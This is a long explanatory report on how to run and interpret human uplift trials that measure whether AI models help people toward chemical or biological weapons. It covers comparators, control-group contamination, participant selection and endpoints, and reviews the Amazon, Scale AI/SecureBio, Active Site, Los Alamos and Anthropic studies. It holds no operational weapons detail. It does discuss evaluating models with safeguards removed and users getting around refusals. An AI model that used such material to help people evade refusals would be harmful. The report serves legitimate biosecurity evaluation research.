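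No model reaches the threshold when compared with its predecessor, but the third does when compared with the starting comparator. If 5% of attempts succeeded at the start, nearly 19% would succeed after the fifth release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* calls it a "slippery slope" to make an open-weight release depend on comparison with the developer's previous one. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees used the image of the boiling frog, which doesn't notice the water heating up. The same gradual increase can happen across an industry without any developer making five releases, if each company compares its model with its rivals' latest.

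Williams and colleagues cite a European transport principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This prevents backsliding in transport because the existing systems are fairly safe, but in AI, each more capable release raises the level of danger that the next one may match. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts most mature safety-critical industries, which judge risk against a stable baseline, with AI developers, which use a variety of baselines, some of which shift.

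Critics also doubt that a model adds no risk when a competitor's model is equally capable. Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which a company with such a model could weaken its safeguards to the competitor's level without increasing the risk of misuse. Attackers must know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

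If the control group in a trial has last year's model and the assisted group has both that model and the new one, the result includes any benefit from combining them. It is harder to reproduce how much real attackers know about which models are helpful. When researchers give the control group the most helpful existing model, they also show it which model to use, which a real attacker might not know, so the measured uplift could be too small.

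When developers assess marginal risk against competitors' models, the least careful developer can set the standard for the rest. Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies, among 13 organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025, referred to competitors' models in this way. OpenAI's 2025 framework limits this problem by requiring OpenAI's safeguards to stay more protective than the other developer's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lowered Google DeepMind's score on risk tolerance because the company's framework allows comparisons with competitors to justify deployment.

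Meta's framework of February 2025 is an extreme example of this logic. A model reached its critical threshold only if the threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this means that if two equally dangerous models were available, neither would reach the threshold, because the scenario could occur with the other. Williams and colleagues compare the problem to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that its negligence made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

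A fixed-year comparator addresses the accumulation argument because the denominator stays the same however many models are released. But it is less informative about any single release. A new model that copies one already on sale could show a very large uplift over the tools of 2021, and the evaluator would learn nothing about whether withholding it would help.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The added risk matters for deciding whether one company should release one model, provided the three conditions roughly hold. The total risk since a fixed date matters for judging whether safeguards across the industry, or public defences, still match what people can do. If the policy sets a capability threshold, an evaluator who can afford only one comparator should probably use the tools of a fixed year, since a threshold that rises with every release can't serve as a warning.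 With more money, it is better to have two control groups, one without AI and one with the best existing models. In the opening example these would give ratios of 2.4 and 1.2, and the difference would show how much of the danger was already public.

Developers should state whether their baseline is pre-AI or post-AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that they do not do this consistently, and recommends that they also prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

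The practitioners in the RAND-led study warned that an outdated baseline leads to comparisons with conditions that no longer exist, while a moving one can hide a large change. They proposed conventions to make the choice of baseline explicit. Researchers would describe the technology or way of working that the model replaces, and match the comparator to the decision the result will inform. For common settings such as academic research or professional services, the field could agree on standard bundles of permitted tools. Trials with the same bundle would be easier to compare, but someone would have to update the bundles, and each update would raise the problem of moving baselines again.

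### How contamination hides uplift

Contamination occurs when people in the control group use AI that the protocol forbids. One interviewee expected cheating to be a much bigger problem in these studies than in drug trials, especially with an internet-only control group. Patients in a drug trial probably can't get the drug elsewhere, but a participant with a browser can open a chatbot in another tab. Contamination can also be accidental, as when someone reads the AI-written answer at the top of a search page. Spillover is a related problem in which control participants pick up the model's advice from classmates or colleagues in the assisted group.

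The choice of comparator determines what counts as contamination. A control participant who uses last year's chatbot breaks the rules of an internet-only trial, but follows the design of a trial whose control group is meant to use existing models.

Secret AI use in the control group usually makes the model look less helpful than it is. Suppose 10% of people succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it, so the true uplift is 20 percentage points. The developer's threshold is 15 points, as in the first section. Now suppose 30% of the control group secretly use AI as good as the tested model. The control group's success rate becomes 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30, or 16%. The trial then measures an uplift of 14 points instead of 20, and a ratio of 1.9 instead of 3. Because 14 points is below the threshold, the developer may conclude that the model needs no stronger safeguards.

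Removing the rule-breakers from the analysis can create a new error, because random assignment made the two groups comparable and removing people from one of them undoes that. Suppose the control group has 100 people, ten of whom would have succeeded without AI, and 30 who broke the rules. If the keenest participants cheated, six of those ten might be among the rule-breakers. The remaining 70 people then have four successes, or 5.7%, and the apparent uplift rises to 24 points. If the rule-breakers would all have failed without AI, the remaining 70 have all ten successes, or 14.3%, and the apparent uplift falls to 16 points.

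*Principles and Guidelines* therefore recommends an intention-to-treat analysis as the main result. This compares people by the group they were assigned to, whatever they used. As a check, researchers can estimate the complier-average causal effect, which is the effect among people whose use of the model depended on their assignment. To do this, they divide the measured uplift by the difference in AI use between the groups. In the example, everyone in the assisted group and 30% of the control group used the model, a difference of 70 percentage points, so the estimate is 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20 points, which is the true uplift. If only 80% of the assisted group had used it, the measured uplift would have been 10 points and the difference in use 50 percentage points, which again gives 20.

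The correction assumes that the forbidden AI was as good as the tested model. If it gave only half the benefit, the control group would reach 13% and the measured uplift would be 17 points. Dividing by 0.7 would then give about 24 points, which is too high.

The intention-to-treat figure suits an employer deciding whether to buy an AI tool, because some staff will ignore the tool and others already use something similar. For a safety decision, though, uncorrected contamination makes a dangerous model look safer, so the corrected figure deserves equal prominence, along with the share of each group that used AI.

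### Keeping AI out of the control group

The practitioners suggested issuing restricted laptops, such as locked-down Chromebooks, and blocking AI sites on the network. Blocking chatbot addresses isn't enough by itself, because AI answers in search results come from the same address as the ordinary links, and participants can still use a phone at home. The practitioners also suggested reducing spillover by scheduling the two groups at different times or recruiting people who don't know each other.

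Restrictions on equipment and reference sites should apply to both groups. If only the control group gets a slow laptop that blocks useful reference sites, its score will fall and some of the measured uplift will come from the laptop.

Monitoring can catch some AI use that blocking misses. *Principles and Guidelines* lists activity logs, browser extensions and screen recordings, and recommends that researchers define compliance in advance, for instance as using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. Screen recordings are particularly useful for detecting accidental contamination, because they can show an AI answer even if the participant never noticed it.

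After the study, researchers can offer an amnesty, a period in which participants may admit to using AI without losing pay or facing any other penalty. The researchers then know whose data to treat differently. An amnesty can identify people who used AI on a phone, out of sight of the monitoring software, but not people who don't realise that they used AI. Announcing it at the start might encourage some participants to break the rules, since they would know they could admit it later without penalty.

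Several interviewees wanted researchers to design incentives for following the rules, and not to rely on monitoring and detection alone. A large bonus for success makes volunteers try harder, as a real attacker would, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Weaker incentives reduce both cheating and effort. Trial length involves a similar tradeoff. Researchers can easily police a supervised afternoon, but they learn little from it about a project that would take months. Over several months at home, almost anyone could find a way around the rules.

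Since no remedy catches everyone, it helps to estimate how much contamination remains. Suppose the logs identify 20 people in the control group who used AI, and 18 people confess, 12 of whom the logs also identified. The logs therefore identified two-thirds of those who confessed. If they identified the same share of all rule-breakers, there were about 30, of whom four neither appeared in the logs nor confessed. The true total is probably higher, because someone careful enough to avoid the logs is also less likely to confess.

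## Choosing whose performance is measured

Participants' room for improvement limits how much uplift a trial can measure. Suppose four groups attempt the same laboratory planning task, and half of each group can use the same model.

| Participants | Succeed with internet only | Succeed with the model | Absolute uplift (points) | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with no science education | 1% | 1% | 0 | 1 |
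| Science graduates | 10% | 20% | 10 | 2 |
| Doctoral students in the field | 40% | 65% | 25 | 1.6 |
| Leading specialists | 92% | 95% | 3 | 1.03 |

Whether or not they use AI, nearly all people without science education fail (a floor effect) and nearly all specialists succeed (a ceiling effect). If the developer required stronger safeguards at an absolute uplift of 15 points, only a trial with doctoral students would trigger them. If the threshold were instead an uplift ratio of 1.8, a trial with science graduates would trigger them, but one with doctoral students would not.

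An easier task would raise all four groups' scores, so the beginners might gain the most from the model and the doctoral students very little. Before the trial starts, evaluators can check for this by giving the task to a few people from the intended group without the model.

### Who counts as a novice

Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* sets a minimum and maximum level of training for each type of weapon.

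| Weapon | Least training allowed | Most training allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | An unfinished major or minor in the field, or equivalent experience |
| Biological | One college-level course in a relevant life science (anatomy, nutrition and ecology do not count) | An unfinished major or minor in the field, or equivalent experience |
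| Radiological | One college-level course that covers radiation | An unfinished major in physics or a related field, with relevant courses |
| Nuclear | None | Two courses in nuclear science |

The team excluded people with no training because it thought they couldn't turn a model's instructions into action and would face so many other obstacles that even a very capable model would add little risk. It made an exception for nuclear weapons, where the scenario involved smuggling stolen material, which no ordinary course teaches. The trial could have tested the prediction that untrained people can't act on instructions by including a small group of them. That prediction may also become less accurate as models get better at explaining.

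To justify the upper limit, the team argued that more skilled people can already plan or carry out an attack, so including them would inflate the measured uplift. This is wrong for a trial with a control group, because the comparison subtracts what people could already do. If skilled people could succeed unaided, including them would lower the measured uplift, as the specialists do in the invented example. The team's better reason was that most safety policies concern whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat, a group that excludes experts.

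The limits that trials set on participants' qualifications don't match every policy. Someone with a chemistry degree is too qualified for Amazon's chemical trial but fits Anthropic's description of a person with a basic technical background. An evaluator therefore couldn't use Amazon's result to decide whether a model had reached Anthropic's threshold.

Applying such rules also takes a lot of recruiting. The team invited over 7,000 people, more than 2,000 registered, and 527 remained after staff checked every registrant's background.

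### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used a looser definition of a novice in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The team came mostly from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They accepted people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and relied on self-reports. One participant working without a model later wrote that they had drawn on past laboratory work.

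Ten people, most with backgrounds such as English, film or psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI models and with the internet only. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did longer coding and design tasks, usually one task each in one condition. The assisted participants could use several models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the study measured the uplift from a set of models rather than from any one of them.

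The tasks came from eight benchmarks. Participants had up to 90 minutes for each question on virology, human pathogens, molecular biology and general laboratory research. They had four hours for each question from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, six hours for each question from World Class Biology, five hours for each coding task, and 13 hours for a virology design exercise. Participants could stop early if they had made no progress since their last half-hourly check-in.

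Overall, the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The uplift ratio, as used in the other sections, is about 3.5. Using the odds ratio instead would make the result appear to pass a 4-fold threshold when it does not.

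The gains varied by task. Scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test and from 10.4% to 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. On one coding task they rose from 16.7% to 77.8%, while on another everyone in both groups scored zero. On the virology design exercise, people with models averaged 53.4% and people without them 58.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, which they think left less for the models to add.

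Experts had taken four of the benchmarks without AI models, and the novices with models beat them on three. The novices scored 27.7% against the experts' 22.2% on virology and 41.3% against 31.0% on pathogens, but they scored lower on molecular biology, at 25.3% against 32.5%. The comparison favors the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. It also doesn't show how the novices would compare with experts who used the same models. Ten people produced all the written results, so one or two unusually able participants could have changed the scores noticeably.

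### When the model does better alone

The models often scored higher alone than the novices who used them. The last column divides the novices' score by the models' score.

| Benchmark | Novices with models | Models alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | 1.0 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | 0.5 |
| LAB-Bench (laboratory research) | 42.2% | 60.5% | 0.7 |
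| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | 1.3 |

People clearly did better than the models only on Humanity's Last Exam. Zhang and colleagues suggest that conversation between person and model was especially valuable there. Another possible explanation is that a few participants found the benchmark's questions posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on it early.

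On the molecular biology test, the novices could have roughly doubled their score by copying a strong model's answers. Instead, 83% of the participants with models tried to check the models' output, and about half were unsure which of several models to trust. Checking usually helps people who know the subject, but a novice may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

If novices using a model score far below the model alone, the trial partly measured how well people currently use AI, which can improve while the model stays the same. A developer deciding on a release has to consider the whole time the model will be available, so the novices' score probably understates the eventual uplift. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees wanted studies to separate how well people use AI for a task today from how well they would use it a few years after launch. Evaluators could estimate later performance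 by adding a group thoroughly trained to use the model.

A model's own score poorly predicts how well people will do practical work with its help, because they can't finish an experiment just by copying an answer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), novices who worked in a laboratory for eight weeks completed the workflow no more often with models than without them.

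### Whether novice trials warn too late

Critics of novice trials argue that as models improve, they will help trained biologists before they help people who have never worked in a laboratory. A biologist knows what to ask, can spot a bad answer and has the practical skill to use a good one. If developers wait for novices to succeed, models that greatly help skilled attackers may already have been on sale for a long time.

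Some past attackers had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that pursued chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science. A senior researcher in American biodefence probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. These cases are an argument for studying people who have some expertise but are stuck on a particular step.

The main reply is that there are far more novices. The following figures are invented and based on the assumption that one person in a million in every group would attempt an attack.

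| Group | People | Would-be attackers | Success without the model | Success with it | Extra successes expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant training | 300 million | 300 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| Science graduates | 10 million | 10 | 2% | 7% | 0.5 |
| Doctoral biologists | 200,000 | 0.2 | 20% | 40% | 0.04 |

The biologists' absolute uplift is 200 times that of the untrained people, yet they add far fewer expected successes. This calculation assumes that everyone acts alone and that each successful attack does the same harm. But a group like Aum Shinrikyo can recruit experts, and an expert's attack might kill many more people. If the biologists' attacks were ten times as deadly, they would add more expected harm than the untrained people.

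The other reply is that the policies often name novices, so a trial with experts can't show directly whether a model has reached Amazon's threshold or OpenAI's High threshold. A novice trial would be just as unsuitable for OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's CB-2, which concern experts and well-resourced teams. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic treats several of its models as already able to help people with basic technical backgrounds significantly, so its assessment has moved to the higher level and concentrates on whether a model can replace expert researchers or speed them up.

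The critics are probably right that testing experts would give the earliest warning, but that doesn't make experts the largest source of risk. An evaluator who can afford only one group might do best with science graduates or people with partial laboratory training. They have enough skill to act on good advice, there are many of them, and several policies describe someone like them.

### Comparing experts with themselves

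Comparing separate groups of experts is difficult because experts are scarce and vary so much in experience. A researcher three years past a doctorate and a laboratory head with 20 years' experience both count as experts. In a small trial, one group could easily end up with more of the stronger experts. OpenAI's 2024 trial included 50 experts and 50 students, but few evaluators can recruit that many experts.

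Critics of novice trials therefore propose a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with the internet only and a different task of similar difficulty with the model. The evaluator compares each person's two scores. Suppose experts' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the model adds 10 points. A trial with two separate groups would need about 210 experts in total for 95% power, whereas a crossover trial would need about 34 if each person's two scores had a correlation of 0.7.

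Half the experts should start with the internet and half with the model, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. Evaluators should also swap which task goes with which condition, in case one task is easier. Some bias can remain, because an expert who uses the model first may learn something that helps on the internet-only task, which would make the uplift look smaller than it is.

Everyone in the crossover group of Amazon's study spent a six-hour session writing a plan without the model, then a four-hour session improving it with the model. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra hours, which would make the model look more helpful than it was. Amazon's decision rule reduces this risk by also requiring a gain among people who had the model from the start.

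### Familiarity with AI

Suppose regular chatbot users gain 30 percentage points from a model and newcomers gain 5. The average uplift would be 25 points in a trial where 80% of participants are regular users, and 10 points in a trial where 20% are. A developer with a threshold of 15 points would conclude that the model exceeds it in the first trial but not in the second.

Recruitment can easily produce a sample of unusually skilled AI users. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience testing models and writing prompts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial on acquiring biological weapons in which the participants were contractors from SepalAI and Mercor. Both firms supply people for AI work, so these contractors were probably more familiar with chatbots than most of the public. That would raise the measured uplift above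 what today's typical novice would get, though the result may be closer to the uplift for novices a few years from now.

Familiarity can also differ between the groups within a trial. If the assisted group has a larger share of regular users, the model will look more helpful. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested measuring AI skill at recruitment, balancing it between the groups, adjusting for it in the analysis, or giving everyone introductory training. Amazon's team asked registrants about their experience with language models and tried to spread each level evenly across its three groups.

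Training everyone to the same standard makes the result easier to interpret, but the trial then measures uplift for trained users, which will usually be higher than for untrained users.

### Time, pay and motivation

A longer trial can reduce the measured uplift by letting people without the model catch up, if they are slow but would eventually succeed. If they are stuck, it can increase the uplift because only the assisted group benefits from the extra hours. Zhang and colleagues mostly saw the second pattern. The assisted participants' scores rose over time on most benchmarks while the others' hardly changed, so the measured uplift would have been smaller in shorter sessions.

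Existing trials give people very different amounts of time. Amazon's participants had six hours to write a plan, Anthropic's had up to two days, and the eight-week laboratory trial ran 39 sessions of four hours each. All are well short of the year that Anthropic's 2025 guidance allowed an attacker.

Volunteers also lack an attacker's motives. Amazon gave each participant a one-page profile of an imagined attacker, with a life history and a grievance, to help them see the task from that person's perspective. This may make the plans more realistic, but it can't make participants care whether their plans work.

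Zhang and colleagues paid $28 an hour for written tasks and $50 for coding. Most participants on the written tasks could not earn a bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to persevere. Low effort probably inflates uplift on short written tasks, because an unmotivated person can paste a question into a chatbot and get a decent answer, but would have to read papers without one. On a project lasting months, low effort could instead reduce uplift, because an assisted participant who loses interest stops asking the model for help when something goes wrong.

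### Models with and without safeguards

The version of the model matters too, because people differ in how well they get around refusals. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with the internet only, 14% with the public model, and 30% with a safeguards-removed model, a version without refusal training or filters. The uplift is 4 points with the public model and 20 with the safeguards-removed model, so the safeguards prevented 16 points of uplift among these novices. They might prevent much less among more persistent or experienced users, or among all users once somebody publishes a reliable way around the refusals.

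For a capability threshold, it is better to test the model with its safeguards removed, because the purpose is to decide whether it needs them. Anthropic did this in its acquisition trial. Testing the public model is useful for checking whether the safeguards work, but a low score on that test can't show that the underlying model is harmless.

Zhang and colleagues used models with their ordinary safeguards and report that 89.6% of assisted participants had little difficulty with the safeguards. They counted everyone whose written notes didn't mention such difficulty as having had little, and many of the tasks were test questions. Someone who openly asked for help with a weapon would probably be refused more often.

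## Defining what counts as success

After choosing the participants and the comparator, an evaluator has to decide what counts as success. Uplift studies mostly use six endpoints, and the same trial can look alarming or reassuring depending on the endpoint.

| Endpoint | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the whole workflow | Whether people can do everything the test requires | Help to people who get further but still fail |
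| Finishing single steps | Where people get stuck, and whether the model gets them past that point | Whether anyone could finish |
| Score on a rubric | Better plans or answers, even if incomplete | A fatal error in an otherwise good plan |
| Number of critical failures | Errors that would ruin the attempt | Errors the graders didn't think to list |
| Time taken | A model that makes people faster | Whether the faster work is right |
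| Experts' estimates of success | Flaws and strengths that no rubric anticipated | Whether the experts are right |

Finishing the whole workflow is the outcome that comes closest to the harm that safety policies describe. But few novices finish, so a trial needs many people to detect a difference. Evaluators can detect smaller effects by measuring steps completed, scores or times, because these measures also include information from the people who failed. They then have to argue that getting further, scoring higher or working faster would eventually lead to success.

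Suppose a rubric, or marking scheme, gives ten points for each of a plan's ten parts, and an error in any part would ruin the attempt. A control participant gets five parts right and an assisted participant gets nine. The assisted participant scores 90 instead of 50 and has one critical failure instead of five, but neither plan would work. The share of plans with no critical failures would show that neither participant succeeded, but it would also stay at zero while models improved a great deal, and might then jump with the next release. Scores and failure counts therefore give earlier warning, while the share of plans with no critical failures is better evidence that people can already succeed.

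Anthropic combined scores with expert judgement in a creative biology trial. Twenty people with PhDs in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on novel biological workflows, some with a model and some with only the internet. According to its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had decided beforehand that a worrying result would require both a significant difference between the groups and at least some participants who fully succeeded. The assisted group scored about twice as high, but the graders did not broadly judge any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Under a threshold based only on the ratio of scores, the result could have counted as worrying. Nobody will carry out the plans to check the experts' estimates, and a new idea that experts find implausible may still work.

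### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest laboratory trial of novice uplift published by February 2026. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, 153 people worked in its laboratory in Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main methods. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. Active Site then randomly assigned 76 people to a group with only the internet and 77 to a group that also had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with their safety filters switched off.

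The participants attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid as a warm-up, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Staff told them the goal of each task but gave them no protocol, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

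The control group's devices blocked chatbots and the AI answers in search results, and participants could read forums but not post. Four of the 76 later said they had occasionally used AI. Leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which participants succeeded only if they completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The team registered this main endpoint before the trial began. Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The p-value was 0.759, which is this high because the team tested only whether the models helped, and the group with models did slightly worse.

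Even this endpoint does not quite measure a whole workflow, because participants did the three tasks separately, with materials supplied for each, and never had to carry one piece of work from start to finish.

The team also registered a partial milestone for each task.

| Task | Success with models | Success with internet only | Milestone with models | Milestone with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
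| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | – | – |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 75% | 64% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 29% | 24% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 13% | 13% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 18% | 9% |

The assisted group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The cell-growing task came closest, with a p-value of 0.059.

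In virus production, more people in the assisted group succeeded than reached the milestone, which the team had intended as an intermediate stage. Participants had received too little material to meet the original requirement for success, so the team lowered it to a fifth of that level after the trial, before anyone knew which group was which. The milestone was a different measurement, so people could miss it and still succeed. Evaluators can use a pilot to check that people who finish a task normally pass its milestone first.

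The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The assisted group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the final step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's summary for general readers counts 16 of 17.) The steps are not independent, because the same people appear at every step and a group that starts with a lead tends to keep it. The result is therefore weaker evidence than getting at least 21 heads from 22 fair coins, which would happen only about once in 180,000 tries. In a more cautious analysis of how far people got, the team estimated a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that the models helped.

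The assisted group also grew cells about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02), if people who never succeeded are counted as still trying at the end. Among those who succeeded, the assisted group took a median of three attempts and the control group took four. For assembling DNA, assisted participants first requested materials sooner, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate as the control group. The models frequently gave them wrong sequences and materials. Timing only the first request would have shown uplift on this task.

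Because so few people finished the core tasks, the team ran an extra analysis, not planned in advance, that combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that access to AI multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This means the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model and its starting assumptions are right. The range includes both a moderate loss and a large gain. Three alternative models gave broadly similar pooled estimates, so the 1.42 does not depend on one arbitrary modeling choice.

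A ratio for one task doesn't apply to the whole workflow. If the models multiplied success at each of the three core tasks by 1.42, the share of people who finished all three would rise 2.9-fold if success at each task were independent, but it was far from independent. In the control group, 12% succeeded at virus production, which participants could attempt only after growing cells. If those people had been no better than the rest at assembling DNA, about 2% of the group would have finished all three tasks, but 6.6% did. A few strong participants evidently did well at everything. The whole-workflow endpoint therefore depends heavily on people who might have managed without AI, and provides little information about the many who got stuck earlier.

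### Several headlines from one trial

Each row below is accurate, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different impression of the trial.

| Endpoint | With models against internet only | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% against 6.6% | AI does not help novices do laboratory work |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% against 55.3%, p = 0.059 | No significant gain in growing cells |
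| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% against 62.5%, p = 0.025 | AI significantly improves a laboratory skill |
| Time to grow cells | Six days sooner, p = 0.02 | AI speeds up laboratory work |
| Separate steps | Ahead at 21 of 22 | AI helps at nearly every step |
| Typical task, analysed afterwards | 1.42 times the success | AI may raise success by about 40% |

The result for all three core tasks should be the main finding because the team chose that endpoint in advance. It does not rule out a benefit from AI, though. The published 95% interval for the uplift ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled success or cut it by about three-quarters. The other endpoints make a modest benefit more likely than none, but they can't show whether that benefit would eventually have led more people to finish.

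The figure for regular attenders covers the 128 people who came to at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Leaving out the others can make the randomly assigned groups less comparable, so the significant p-value is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Forecasts and lessons

In a companion survey, specialists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) expected 12% of the control group and 27% of the assisted group to finish the core tasks. The control group's actual completion rate was about half the forecast, and the assisted group's was about a fifth. In planning the study, the researchers had assumed even higher rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They had also assumed that 58.5% of the control group would assemble the DNA, but only 18% did.

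These misjudgements left the trial too small for its main endpoint. Given the control group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and 73% for a tripling.

A co-author who works at METR argues that the trial was useful despite this. The result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters, and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The trial also measured what novices can do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. That baseline would help people interpret an uplift found in a later trial, such as 15 percentage points.

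Timing is harder to fix, because four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The co-author proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker benchmarks used for each release still predict what people can do. This schedule suits closed models, because a company can strengthen their safeguards later if a trial finds a problem, but not releases that the company can't reverse, such as those with downloadable weights.

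Staffing was a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, between the co-author's estimates for two leading biology benchmarks ($0.4 million and $2.9 million), but it took a team of four more than a year. Trials of whether AI helps expert teams with novel weapons would be even more difficult, partly because success is much harder to define for new research than for an established protocol. The co-author wants pilots of such studies to begin now.

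The co-author also warns that nobody knows yet whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. Participants may not have got all the help the models could give. For example, 40% of the assisted group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Companies should therefore have safeguards ready before a trial shows an urgent need for them. That seems right, since the results appeared about six months after the last session.

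### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a much smaller pilot, whose results depend on what counts as success. Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, ran it with ten of its employees, none of whom had laboratory experience. They spent three days trying to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five of them used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five used only the internet. Anyone who failed could try a second time.

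| Endpoint | With o1 | Internet only | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Analysis confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 |

(The paper's text mentions one extra control success at the second attempt, but its total and results table imply two.) A developer with a threshold of 2 would see a warning in the first row and none in the others, though each difference depends on one or two people. An expert also gave some help to anyone who got stuck, so the figures don't show what participants could have done alone.

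The Los Alamos team argues against relying on a single pass-or-fail test. They see little point in formal significance tests for these studies because people differ so much in aptitude and motivation, and success is so hard to measure. They recommend splitting the protocol into segments, letting participants attempt each segment even if they failed the previous one, and recording the number and type of mistakes in each. They also want to give observers' notes on how people use the model as much weight as the quantitative results.

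In their pilot, nearly everyone in both groups passed the first day, but on the second day three of five passed with o1, compared with one of four without it. Everyone who reached the third day passed it, so the second day had the most room for uplift. In preliminary work with a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice, the model repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. A pass-or-fail result would not have recorded this error, which suggested a possible safeguard of having the model refuse to give specific instructions for laboratory equipment.

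When participants can start each segment afresh, they don't suffer the consequences of earlier mistakes, so a model could help with every segment and still not help anyone finish the whole job. The Los Alamos team also writes that nobody currently needs a single go or no-go answer from these studies. That is doubtful for developers, who use uplift trials to decide which safeguards a model needs. Detailed records show how uplift happens, but a developer with a threshold still has to know which result counts as crossing it.

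### Naming the main endpoint in advance

Critics of multiple endpoints point out that researchers can pick whichever one suits them. If a model has no effect and a study tests ten independent endpoints at the usual 0.05 level, the chance that at least one will look significant is about 40%. A developer that wants a reassuring result can get one even more easily, because most endpoints in a small trial will show no significant difference.

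Researchers can make clear which outcome matters most by registering one primary endpoint before the trial and treating the rest as secondary. Active Site did so, and also registered a detailed analysis plan before it learned which participants were in which group. Without the registered endpoint, readers could not have known whether the main finding was meant to be the core tasks, the cell-growing result or the count of steps.

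The team did not adjust its secondary results for the number of tests because it considered each task a distinct skill and thought adjustment would be too strict. With four secondary tests, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19% if they are independent. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by four, which gives a limit of 0.0125, and the p-value of 0.025 among regular attenders is above that limit.

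Registration also doesn't guarantee a sensible endpoint. If hardly anyone can finish a workflow, even a helpful model will probably show no significant uplift, and a developer could follow its registered plan exactly and still learn very little. Active Site had no motive to choose an endpoint that would hide uplift, but its main endpoint turned out to be too hard. A larger pilot would help, as would registering a fallback, such as using the furthest step reached if fewer than 10% of the control group finish.

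### Anthropic's protocol trials

Anthropic counts critical failures in trials where people with PhD-level expertise write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. The consultancy Deloitte designed the task and the rubric, which allows for up to 18 critical failures. A model is more worrying when there are fewer failures, because the protocol is then more useful.

| Model | Time allowed | Mean score of assisted group | Uplift ratio | Mean critical failures |
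|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Not stated | 0.40 | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.67 | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | Not stated | 6.6 |
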